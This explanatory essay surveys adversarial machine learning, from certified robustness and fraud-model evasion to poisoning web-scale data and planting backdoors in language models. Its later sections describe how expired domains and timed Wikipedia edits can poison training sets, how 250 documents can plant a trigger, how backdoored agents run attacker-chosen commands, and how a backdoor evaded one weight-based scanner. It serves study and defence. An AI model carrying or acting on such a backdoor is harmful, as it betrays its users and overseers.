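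The gradient is zero within the flattened range. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, as several of the failed defences did. They also report that it improves robustness to black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the method reduces robust accuracy only slightly. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's designers. A cautious reader could use the robust accuracy of the same models without MeanSparse, which is 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet.

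Robust accuracy under AutoAttack measures how well a model resists an attacker with full access to it. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested four strong ImageNet models against both AutoAttack and weaker attackers. AutoAttack succeeded 26% to 28% of the time, while two black-box attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less. Black-box attacks often rely on a substitute model that resembles an ordinary network, so an attacker with a better substitute might succeed more often.

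The ranking of models can also change with the type of attack. In *RobustBlack*, the model that did best against AutoAttack did worse against black-box attacks than the other leading models. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and attacks developed on ordinary networks can exploit the ordinary part.

### Would more computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out hundreds of training runs on CIFAR-10 to find out how robustness depends on scale. They fitted the results to formulas, of which the simplest form is

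*L* = *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b* + *E*.

Here *L* is the loss, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and *E* is the loss that remains however large they become. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the researchers generated millions of artificial ones. Fuller versions of the formula account for their quality.

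According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A model with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, then beat the old 267-million-parameter model by about one percentage point. Training with more computation produced the 73.71% model to which Amini and colleagues later applied MeanSparse.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited artificial data of perfect quality. They estimate that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. Performing 10³⁰ operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

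To find out where the remaining errors came from, the researchers examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that this model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered pictures. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become too unclear to recognise, and in others the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, which misled people as well as the network.

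This is a problem for the formal definition of robustness, which assumes that *y* remains the correct label after any change within the budget. At 8/255 on such small pictures, this assumption is sometimes false. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% instead of 73.71%. Invalid pictures account for about 7 of the model's 26 percentage points of error, and the other 19 are failures on pictures that people could still read.

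The study puts average human accuracy on the attacked pictures at 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formulas predict. The match deserves little weight, because all three people belonged to the research team, the estimate assumes that they would have correctly labelled every picture the model got right, and the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any model anyone has trained. A safer conclusion is that scale alone will not close the gap with a realistic amount of computing. Even if the estimate of 3,000 years were a thousand times too high, training a model to classify tiny photographs would still take three years on 25,000 chips.

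### Randomized smoothing

All the robust accuracies above are upper estimates. A certified defence gives a lower bound, because it comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explained in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods of proof had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and networks of that size are too small for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs and doesn't need to analyse its internal workings.

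The method turns any classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier *g*. To label an input, *g* makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs *f* on all of them, and returns the most common label. Let *pA* be the probability that *f* gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer after any change with an ℓ2 norm below

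*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two converted values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On a picture with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could use up this radius by moving one value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each.

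The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around the original and the changed input. If an attacker's change δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap, so the probabilities of *f*'s answers cannot change much. With two labels, the worst possible *f* divides the space along a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the probability of the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 reduces it from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a change of size 0.5 reduces it to about 0.61. At size 0.64 it reaches one half, and the answer can flip. Any other *f* with the same *pA* gives the original label at least this probability, so the proof does not depend on how the network works inside.

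The network has to recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more detail. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using one with 44% ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate and took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Labelling a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but *g* then gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can increase that rate by choosing a change that makes the top two labels almost equally common. This never produces a wrong answer, but stopping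 the model from labelling a picture may be enough for a saboteur.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It also covers only changes within the ℓ2 radius, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger one. The restriction matters for ImageNet, where a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker changes each of them by 4/255, the leaderboard's limit, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 6.1, twice the radius at which certified accuracy was already down to 12%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

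## Does robust training stop fraud?

A norm weights every feature equally, which makes some sense for pixels but little for card payments. The changes a thief can make depend on what each one costs and whether the payment still works.

Fraud is mostly evasion, because the fraudster wants the model to get his own input wrong and has no reason to damage the model. But the altered input must still serve his purpose. The payment has to bring in money or goods, the spam has to advertise something, the malicious program has to run, and the face shown to the camera has to pass for the account holder's.

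Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, suggest that the main difference between fooling an image classifier and fooling a malware detector may be that the altered program must still work. Changing one byte may crash a program, while a picture with one altered pixel is still a picture. Replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what the program does. Adding text to the end of a program file takes far less work than adding new requests to the operating system.

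### Spam and the first formal game

At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning spam filter to beat another. His filter learned which words to add to a spam message, without changing the advertisement itself, so that the other filter would let it through.

Even a crude attack can get more spam past a filter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested a standard spam filter by adding to spam messages a word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, though the result varied widely over 100 repetitions.

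Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The ideal solution to such a game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, but finding one quickly becomes too complex. As Rios Insua and colleagues explain, Dalvi's team therefore let the players take turns. The classifier trains as if nobody were manipulating its inputs, the adversary works out the best attack on it, the classifier works out the best response, and so on. Adversarial training repeats a similar exchange inside the training program.

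The 2004 game assumes that each player knows the other's options and payoffs. Rios Insua and colleagues object that this is unrealistic in security, where attackers hide what they know and want. A bank can only estimate what a stolen card costs and what the thief earns from it.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank scores each payment by adding 2 points for every thousand dollars, 1.5 points if the device is new to the account, and 1 point if the connection is foreign. It blocks any payment that scores 3 or more.

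A thief abroad who tries to take $1,000 using a new device scores 2 for the amount, 1.5 for the device and 1 for the foreign connection, a total of 4.5, and the bank blocks him. If he hides his connection and halves the amount, he scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and gets through. He would get through even if he asked for $749. Any thief who knows about the point for a foreign connection can avoid it, but it still raises the scores of honest travellers.

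The bank can respond by raising the weight on new devices from 1.5 to 3. The disguised $500 theft then scores 4 and fails. But an honest customer's $200 payment from a new phone now scores 3.4, up from 1.9, so the bank blocks it too. Every payment from a new device now scores at least 3, however small.

A weight in between doesn't resolve the conflict. If the weight on new devices is *w*, a payment from one passes only if it is under (3 − *w*)/2 thousand dollars, whether the thief or the honest customer sends it. At *w* = 2, the limit is $500. If the thief settles for $200, his payment matches the customer's on all three features, so no model that uses only those features can tell them apart. Adversarial training can find better weights, but it can't add the missing information. The bank needs something the thief can't easily fake, such as a confirmation from the customer's old phone.

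### Putting a price on each change

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, tried to measure what it costs a thief to fake each part of a payment. They set a cost for each change by interviewing experts at Feedzai, the fraud-detection software company where they worked. The scale runs to 100, which is the cost of making every change at its largest.

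| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, with the other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

These costs replace the norm in the definition of Δ. Melo and colleagues call them illustrative, and another bank's experts might rank them differently.

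The thief also can't directly change many of the numbers the model receives. The Feedzai model used about 250 expert-designed features, including totals and counts over recent payments. If a card's total for the past hour is $1,200 and the thief cuts his current payment from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150. An attack that edits the total directly could create a combination of features that no series of payments would produce. Melo and colleagues therefore changed the raw payment and recalculated the other features, estimating those that would have taken too long to calculate exactly.

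*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) expresses the costs in money and also counts what the attacker earns. The attacker's profit is *g* − *c*, where *g* is the gain from getting an altered payment accepted and *c* is the cost of the alterations. He goes ahead if the profit is at least some margin τ, so he can spend up to *g* − τ. With a margin of $50, he would spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 theft and up to $1,950 to disguise a $2,000 theft. A defence that assumes one fixed budget for every attack ignores this difference, so it may protect small payments too much and large ones too little.

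### What the experiments found

Undefended fraud models are easy to fool in the laboratory. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on 1,000 German loan applications and treated the rejected ones as fraud. The model correctly rejected 82 applications in the test set. Three attacks altered every one of these so that the model accepted it, without changing the applicant's age, credit history or other features the researchers considered fixed. In one case, changing the stated status of the applicant's current account was enough. A lender could often check that claim, so the experiment may exaggerate the danger.

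Cartella and colleagues also sent 44 altered fraudulent transactions to an unnamed fraud-detection system in commercial use. They had developed the alterations on a substitute model. The system gave 35 of the transactions a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without a human check. That is far below the 100% success rate of the laboratory test, but it might be enough for a thief with many stolen cards. They did not test a defence.

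Melo and colleagues tested adversarial training on about 34 million online card payments. Their model consisted of decision trees, which remain common in fraud detection. Such trees provide no useful gradient, so they had to adapt the training method. Their program altered one part of a fraudulent payment at a time, kept the change that lowered the risk score most, then trained the model further on the altered payments. They measured how well the model caught fraud while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest payments. Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% on this measure. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models kept much of their performance. When nobody attacked, the adversarially trained models did 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one.

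Results with neural networks are less consistent. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked five network designs with a combination of gradient methods and evolutionary search, counting an attack only if the altered record obeyed the rules of the data. For loan applications from the online lender Lending Club, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% with one design and from 0.0% to 63.0% with another. With a third design, robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, and accuracy on unaltered applications fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. These figures contradict the paper's statement that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in every case. On phishing addresses, robust accuracy improved with all five designs, to between 56% and 92%.

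How researchers enforce the rules of the data can greatly change the result. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) first attacked a Lending Club model without enforcing any rules, then discarded the invalid records. On average, 3.7 successful attacks remained, which would suggest a very safe model. Many of the invalid records had a monthly instalment that did not match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. When the attack program recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only features that a borrower controls, it produced 2,832.3 valid successes with the same budget.

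Zeng's team then tested adversarial training. They scored each model on how well it ranked fraud or bad loans above honest cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of bad cases in the data.

| Data | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | Adversarially trained model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
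| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Card payments with anonymised features (CCFD) | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 |

Adversarial training produced a large gain on Lending Club. A fifth of those loans are bad, so the ordinary model ranked them worse than chance when attacked. On IEEE-CIS, adversarial training added little because the attack had hardly hurt the ordinary model. When the attack could also change features outside a customer's control, that model's score fell to 0.079, so the limits on what the attacker could change protected the bank more than the training did.

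That comparison probably makes the IEEE-CIS model look better than it is. The attack could change each number by at most 0.1, but switching from Visa to Mastercard changes two numbers by 1, so the attacker could never switch cards. Kireev and colleagues used the same data but let the attacker choose a different card type, email domain and device type, at a price. Against one neural network, nearly every attack succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a thief who can buy another card looks more like Kireev's attacker than Zeng's.

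In most of these tests, the defender had trained against the same kind of attack that the tester used. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), another study of Lending Club data, found substantial gains when the training and test attacks matched. Training on coarse random changes helped less, and its protection carried over less to other attacks. The study recommends training on a mixture.

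Adversarial training can make fraud more profitable if it assumes the wrong motive for the attacker. Kireev and colleagues trained some models to resist any attack below a fixed cost, then tested them against profit-seeking attackers. On home-loan applications, attackers made more profit from some of these models than from undefended ones. Training that accounted for the value of each application worked better, and it also improved resistance to attackers with a fixed budget. A bank that wants to try adversarial training should probably base it on the attacker's likely profit.

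### Malware and faces

In the malware tests in *TabularBench*, all five designs kept a robust accuracy of at least 93% after ordinary training, and adversarial training changed this by at most three percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues describe the malware data as the hardest in their collection to attack, with 24,222 features and rules that tie most of them together. Failed attacks count as correct answers, so the high figures may partly reflect how hard it was to find a successful attack.

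In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that it could get malware past a commercial detector from Cylance by adding text from a harmless program to the malicious files. The text did not affect what the malware did, so the firm could add far more of it than a defence against small changes would cover. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the case as evidence that such attacks already work on deployed systems.

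Skylight Cyber's researchers were looking for weaknesses, not trying to commit fraud. This is common among the published cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world attacks, mainly from ATLAS, the catalogue that grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice on realistic or real systems, where it is unclear who else would want to carry them out.

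ATLAS includes a profitable fraud against face verification. From 2018, two people in China got into a local government's tax system by feeding its face check prepared videos of other people instead of live camera images. They sent false invoices through the system and collected about $77 million. Training the model on slightly altered faces would not have stopped them, because the faces in the videos belonged to the registered users and the model matched them correctly. The system failed to establish that a live person was in front of the camera, and a better test for that would have helped more than a more robust model.

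### Do fraudsters use gradients?

Much of the research on robustness assumes an attacker who calculates gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) reject this assumption in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they brought together researchers from industry and universities and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack.

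*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines machine learning systems that watch networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a model's parameters and usually can't query it. The paper considers simple, blind changes the most practical attack and concludes that defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit for the resources they require in these systems.

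Some gradient attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing, or the victims may have kept quiet. Cartella's team withheld all details of the commercial system they had fooled. Still, a thief has little reason to use gradients if random guessing works. When Melo and colleagues tried up to 500 random combinations of changes on each fraudulent payment, they fooled the ordinary model in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the budget. A thief would need many cards to make that many tries, but no knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) likewise suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever work best.

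Robust training can still be useful despite the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues, because strict robustness doesn't depend on how the attacker finds a change. But their finding affects which changes to include in Δ. A bank would do better to train against easy, obvious changes, such as a hidden connection or a new card, than against tiny adjustments to every number. A lack of gradients doesn't make a model safe either, since *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that altered card payments developed on models with gradients could also work against models without them.

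### Other ways to stop the thief

The simplest alternative to adversarial training is to remove every feature the attacker can change, so that the attacker can no longer affect the model's output. When Kireev and colleagues did this for a model that detects automated Twitter accounts, accuracy barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training was unnecessary. On IEEE-CIS payments, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. On home loans, where the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adversarial training is most useful in cases like the last two, where the features an attacker can fake also carry information the bank needs.

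Crude checks on the input don't replace robust training, because a thief can look like an ordinary customer without using extreme values. Zeng and colleagues pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average before passing them to the model, and found no reliable benefit.

Retraining lets the bank learn the disguises that thieves actually use, but only after it has recognised the fraud. If the bank updates its model monthly, a disguise that works just after an update may keep working for weeks. Melo and colleagues present adversarial training partly as a way to make these expensive updates less frequent. The two methods work well together, since the bank can use each month's fraud to choose which changes to include in the next round of adversarial training.

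Transaction limits reduce the loss when the model is wrong. In the worked example, suppose a stolen card and a hidden connection cost the thief $30. With the original weights, he can take $749 from a new device, for a profit of $719. If the bank allows only $200 a day from a new device until the customer confirms the device on her old phone, his profit on the first day falls to $170. The real customer's $200 payment still goes through, but a customer who wants to spend $600 has to confirm first. The bank doesn't need to know how the thief disguised his payment to apply the limit, though a thief with a thousand cards can still take $200,000 in a day.

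Human investigators can use information the model lacks, for example by ringing the cardholder. They are too slow and expensive to examine every payment, so they mostly see what the model flags, and the six transactions that evaded Cartella's commercial system never reached them. An attacker can also try to avoid altering the fields that investigators are likely to check. When Cartella and colleagues configured one attack to do this, the number of such fields it altered fell from 592 to 214, and it still succeeded every time. The bank can make such attacks harder by also sending investigators a random sample of the payments that the model approved.

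## How can training data be used to sabotage a model, and what limits the damage?

The rival bank's false fraud reports change the bank's model through the monthly retraining, whereas a thief who disguises his payment leaves the model unchanged. This poisoning can harm customers who have never dealt with the rival, and the harm lasts until the bank finds the bad records and retrains the model without them.

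The rival could try to ruin the model as a whole, for example by reporting thousands of ordinary supermarket payments until the model blocks shoppers everywhere. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and consider it usually detectable, because it lowers accuracy, which developers already monitor. In targeted poisoning, the rival reports only payments that resemble those at one competitor's shop. This barely changes overall accuracy and is much harder to defend against.

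A backdoored model behaves normally except when its trigger is present. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training pictures and changing their labels. The network learned to give the new label to any picture with the patch. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A rival could choose a trigger that is rare for most of the year, such as payments at Christmas markets, so that the model fails only in December.

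### A spam filter that learns to block ordinary mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score based on

*P*(*w*) = *N*H *N*S(*w*) / (*N*H *N*S(*w*) + *N*S *N*H(*w*)),

where *N*S and *N*H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and *N*S(*w*) and *N*H(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word. Suppose the filter trains on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary, and the filter learns from them as spam, the score rises to 0.68. The same happens to many of the other words a colleague might use.

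In the experiment, 101 such messages were enough, about 1% of a training set of about 10,000. When the messages used a word list taken from online discussion groups, which includes slang and common misspellings, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, so most people would do better to switch it off. The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort because the messages were enormous. About 200 of them contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

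Every label in this attack was correct, since the attacker's messages really were spam. Checking the labels would not have helped.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted version, in which a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. The attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages with 300 spam messages and correct guesses for only 30% of the words.

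Their main defence tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the errors on mail whose labels are already known, and rejects the message if it adds too many errors. The test caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not distinguish the targeted messages from ordinary spam, because they make the filter mishandle an email that has not yet arrived, and the known mail may contain nothing like it.

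### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

A backdoored model answers the developers' test examples as a clean one would if none of them contains the trigger. If the test examples come from the same poisoned collection as the training data, a few may contain the trigger, but those examples also carry the attacker's label, so the model's wrong answers count as correct.

Running more tests helps little if nobody knows what trigger to look for. A trigger can be any of about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, or it can be a topic, a writing style or a combination of ordinary features.

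*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models, shows that poisoning may be hard to detect from a model's outward behaviour. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded on the chosen task 38.8% of the time, averaged over 12 models. The planted behaviour appeared in other tasks 0.47% of the time on average, and scores on three standard ability tests stayed within one percentage point of the original models'.

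### How poison gets into web data

The rival can poison the bank's data by being a customer. Poisoning a model that trains on the public web looks harder, because the attacker has to know which pages the developer will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to get around this problem.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Anyone who trains a model on the list downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy one and serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. The attacker can't change the captions,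 but replacing the pictures is enough. When the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset, the resulting model mislabelled a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other attack uses Wikipedia. Developers train on official snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it will remain in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into a larger share in most of the other languages they examined. Wikipedia would probably reduce those figures a great deal by blocking accounts and limiting edits.

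The researchers did not poison any data that others could download. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison either one, and found none.

### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and whether it has changed since. For picture lists, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if even one pixel changes. The downloading program discards any picture whose fingerprint differs. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this check after Carlini's team contacted them.

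The check completely stops the attack through expired domains, but it also discards much of the data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched. The other 1.8 million had changed, probably in most cases because websites had resized or re-saved them. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot back while trusted editors review it. With a delay of one day, editors would undo 90% of bad edits in time, compared with 50% with a delay of five minutes.

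A matching fingerprint proves that the picture has not changed since the maintainer saw it, but it may already have been poisoned by then. Records of origin are also useful after an attack. If the bank has logged which account produced each training record and discovers the rival's 500 accounts, it can delete those accounts' records and retrain.

Filters are meant to remove poisoned data, whatever its source. Most look for examples that differ from the rest, or that cluster together in the model's internal signals. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work better against an attacker who controls a fairly large share of the data than against one who plants a few well-hidden examples. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect training, also limits poisoning.

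### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), that means planting 260 million of them, which is hardly practical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

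They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like ordinary text and then switched to gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

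To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 indicated visible gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

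Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. It probably also matters that the clean text does not contain the trigger, so training on it does not teach the model to stop responding to the trigger.

The pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, which made little difference even when increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

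The headline result has important limits. Producing gibberish on command is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor gradually weakened.

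Anthropic argues in its account of the study that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. It also says that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting a page into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

The numbers give some support to this view. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. If it also discarded one clean document in a thousand by mistake, the developer would hardly notice. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents so that 250 got through, and 625 web pages would also be inexpensive.

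### Do backdoors survive later training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data in the later stages of training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

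The backdoor survived later training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

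Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favours the attacker, though it is reasonable if many people use the agent. The poison also made up 0.1% of the training set, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of Souly's 2025 study. Hu and colleagues report that the success rate on the largest model remained above zero at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, but that does not make the attack reliable. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but these results do not show that 250 documents are enough to create one that does.

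Backdoors planted at a later stage may be easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse, about 90 examples, produced an attack that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked, then deactivated it. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor essentially unchanged. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that the stage at which the backdoor was planted explains the different results, but a developer can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

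### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Older methods, designed mainly for image classifiers, search for a small pattern, or trigger, that makes the model give the same answer to almost any picture. They generally assume the trigger is fixed, and Vassilev and colleagues expect them to work less well on triggers that vary between inputs.

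Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner applies a related idea to language models. It gets the model to produce text without a prompt, in the hope that memorised poison will come out, and tries to reconstruct the trigger from that text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner cannot find instructions that an attacker has planted in an assistant's saved memory.

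The method also depends on the model reproducing the poisoned data in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs had anything to do with the planted behaviour. The trigger was a way of writing rather than a fixed phrase, so a model may have less to memorise word for word.

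Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. In tests on two small language models, the method's top candidate was a word or word fragment from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested it against an attacker who knew which parts of the model it examined and kept the backdoor out of them. The method found none of these 16 backdoors, and hiding them did not make them less effective. Defences against altered inputs have often failed in the same way once somebody designed an attack for them.

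A defender can also monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that use a model's internal signals to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without knowing the trigger. The researchers in that experiment planted the backdoors themselves, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on an attacker's backdoors.

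### Letting many models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that, unlike these, comes with a guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one of many slices, based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each slice, and the models vote on each new input. Since each sample belongs to only one slice, inserting or deleting a sample can change at most one vote.

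Suppose the bank trains 240 models, and 150 of them call a payment honest while 90 call it fraud. The lead is 60 votes. Each vote that the rival switches lowers one total and raises the other, so it shrinks the lead by two. After 29 inserted or deleted samples, "honest" still wins by at least 121 to 119. After 30, the result could be a tie at 120 each, which a fixed rule decides. With *v*1 votes for the winner and *v*2 for the runner-up, the answer is therefore safe against roughly

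(*v*1 − *v*2)/2

inserted or deleted samples. Altering an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, and may affect two slices, so the limit for altered records is about 15.

The proof holds whatever the poisoned samples contain, because it assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample gives the attacker complete control of a slice's vote.

This guarantee would not cover 250 planted documents. Covering them would take a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models even if they all agreed. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly's largest model among 500 models, each would get 520 million, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in that study normally received. Voting also works best when there is a short list of possible answers, as at the bank, and 500 language models would rarely write the same paragraph.

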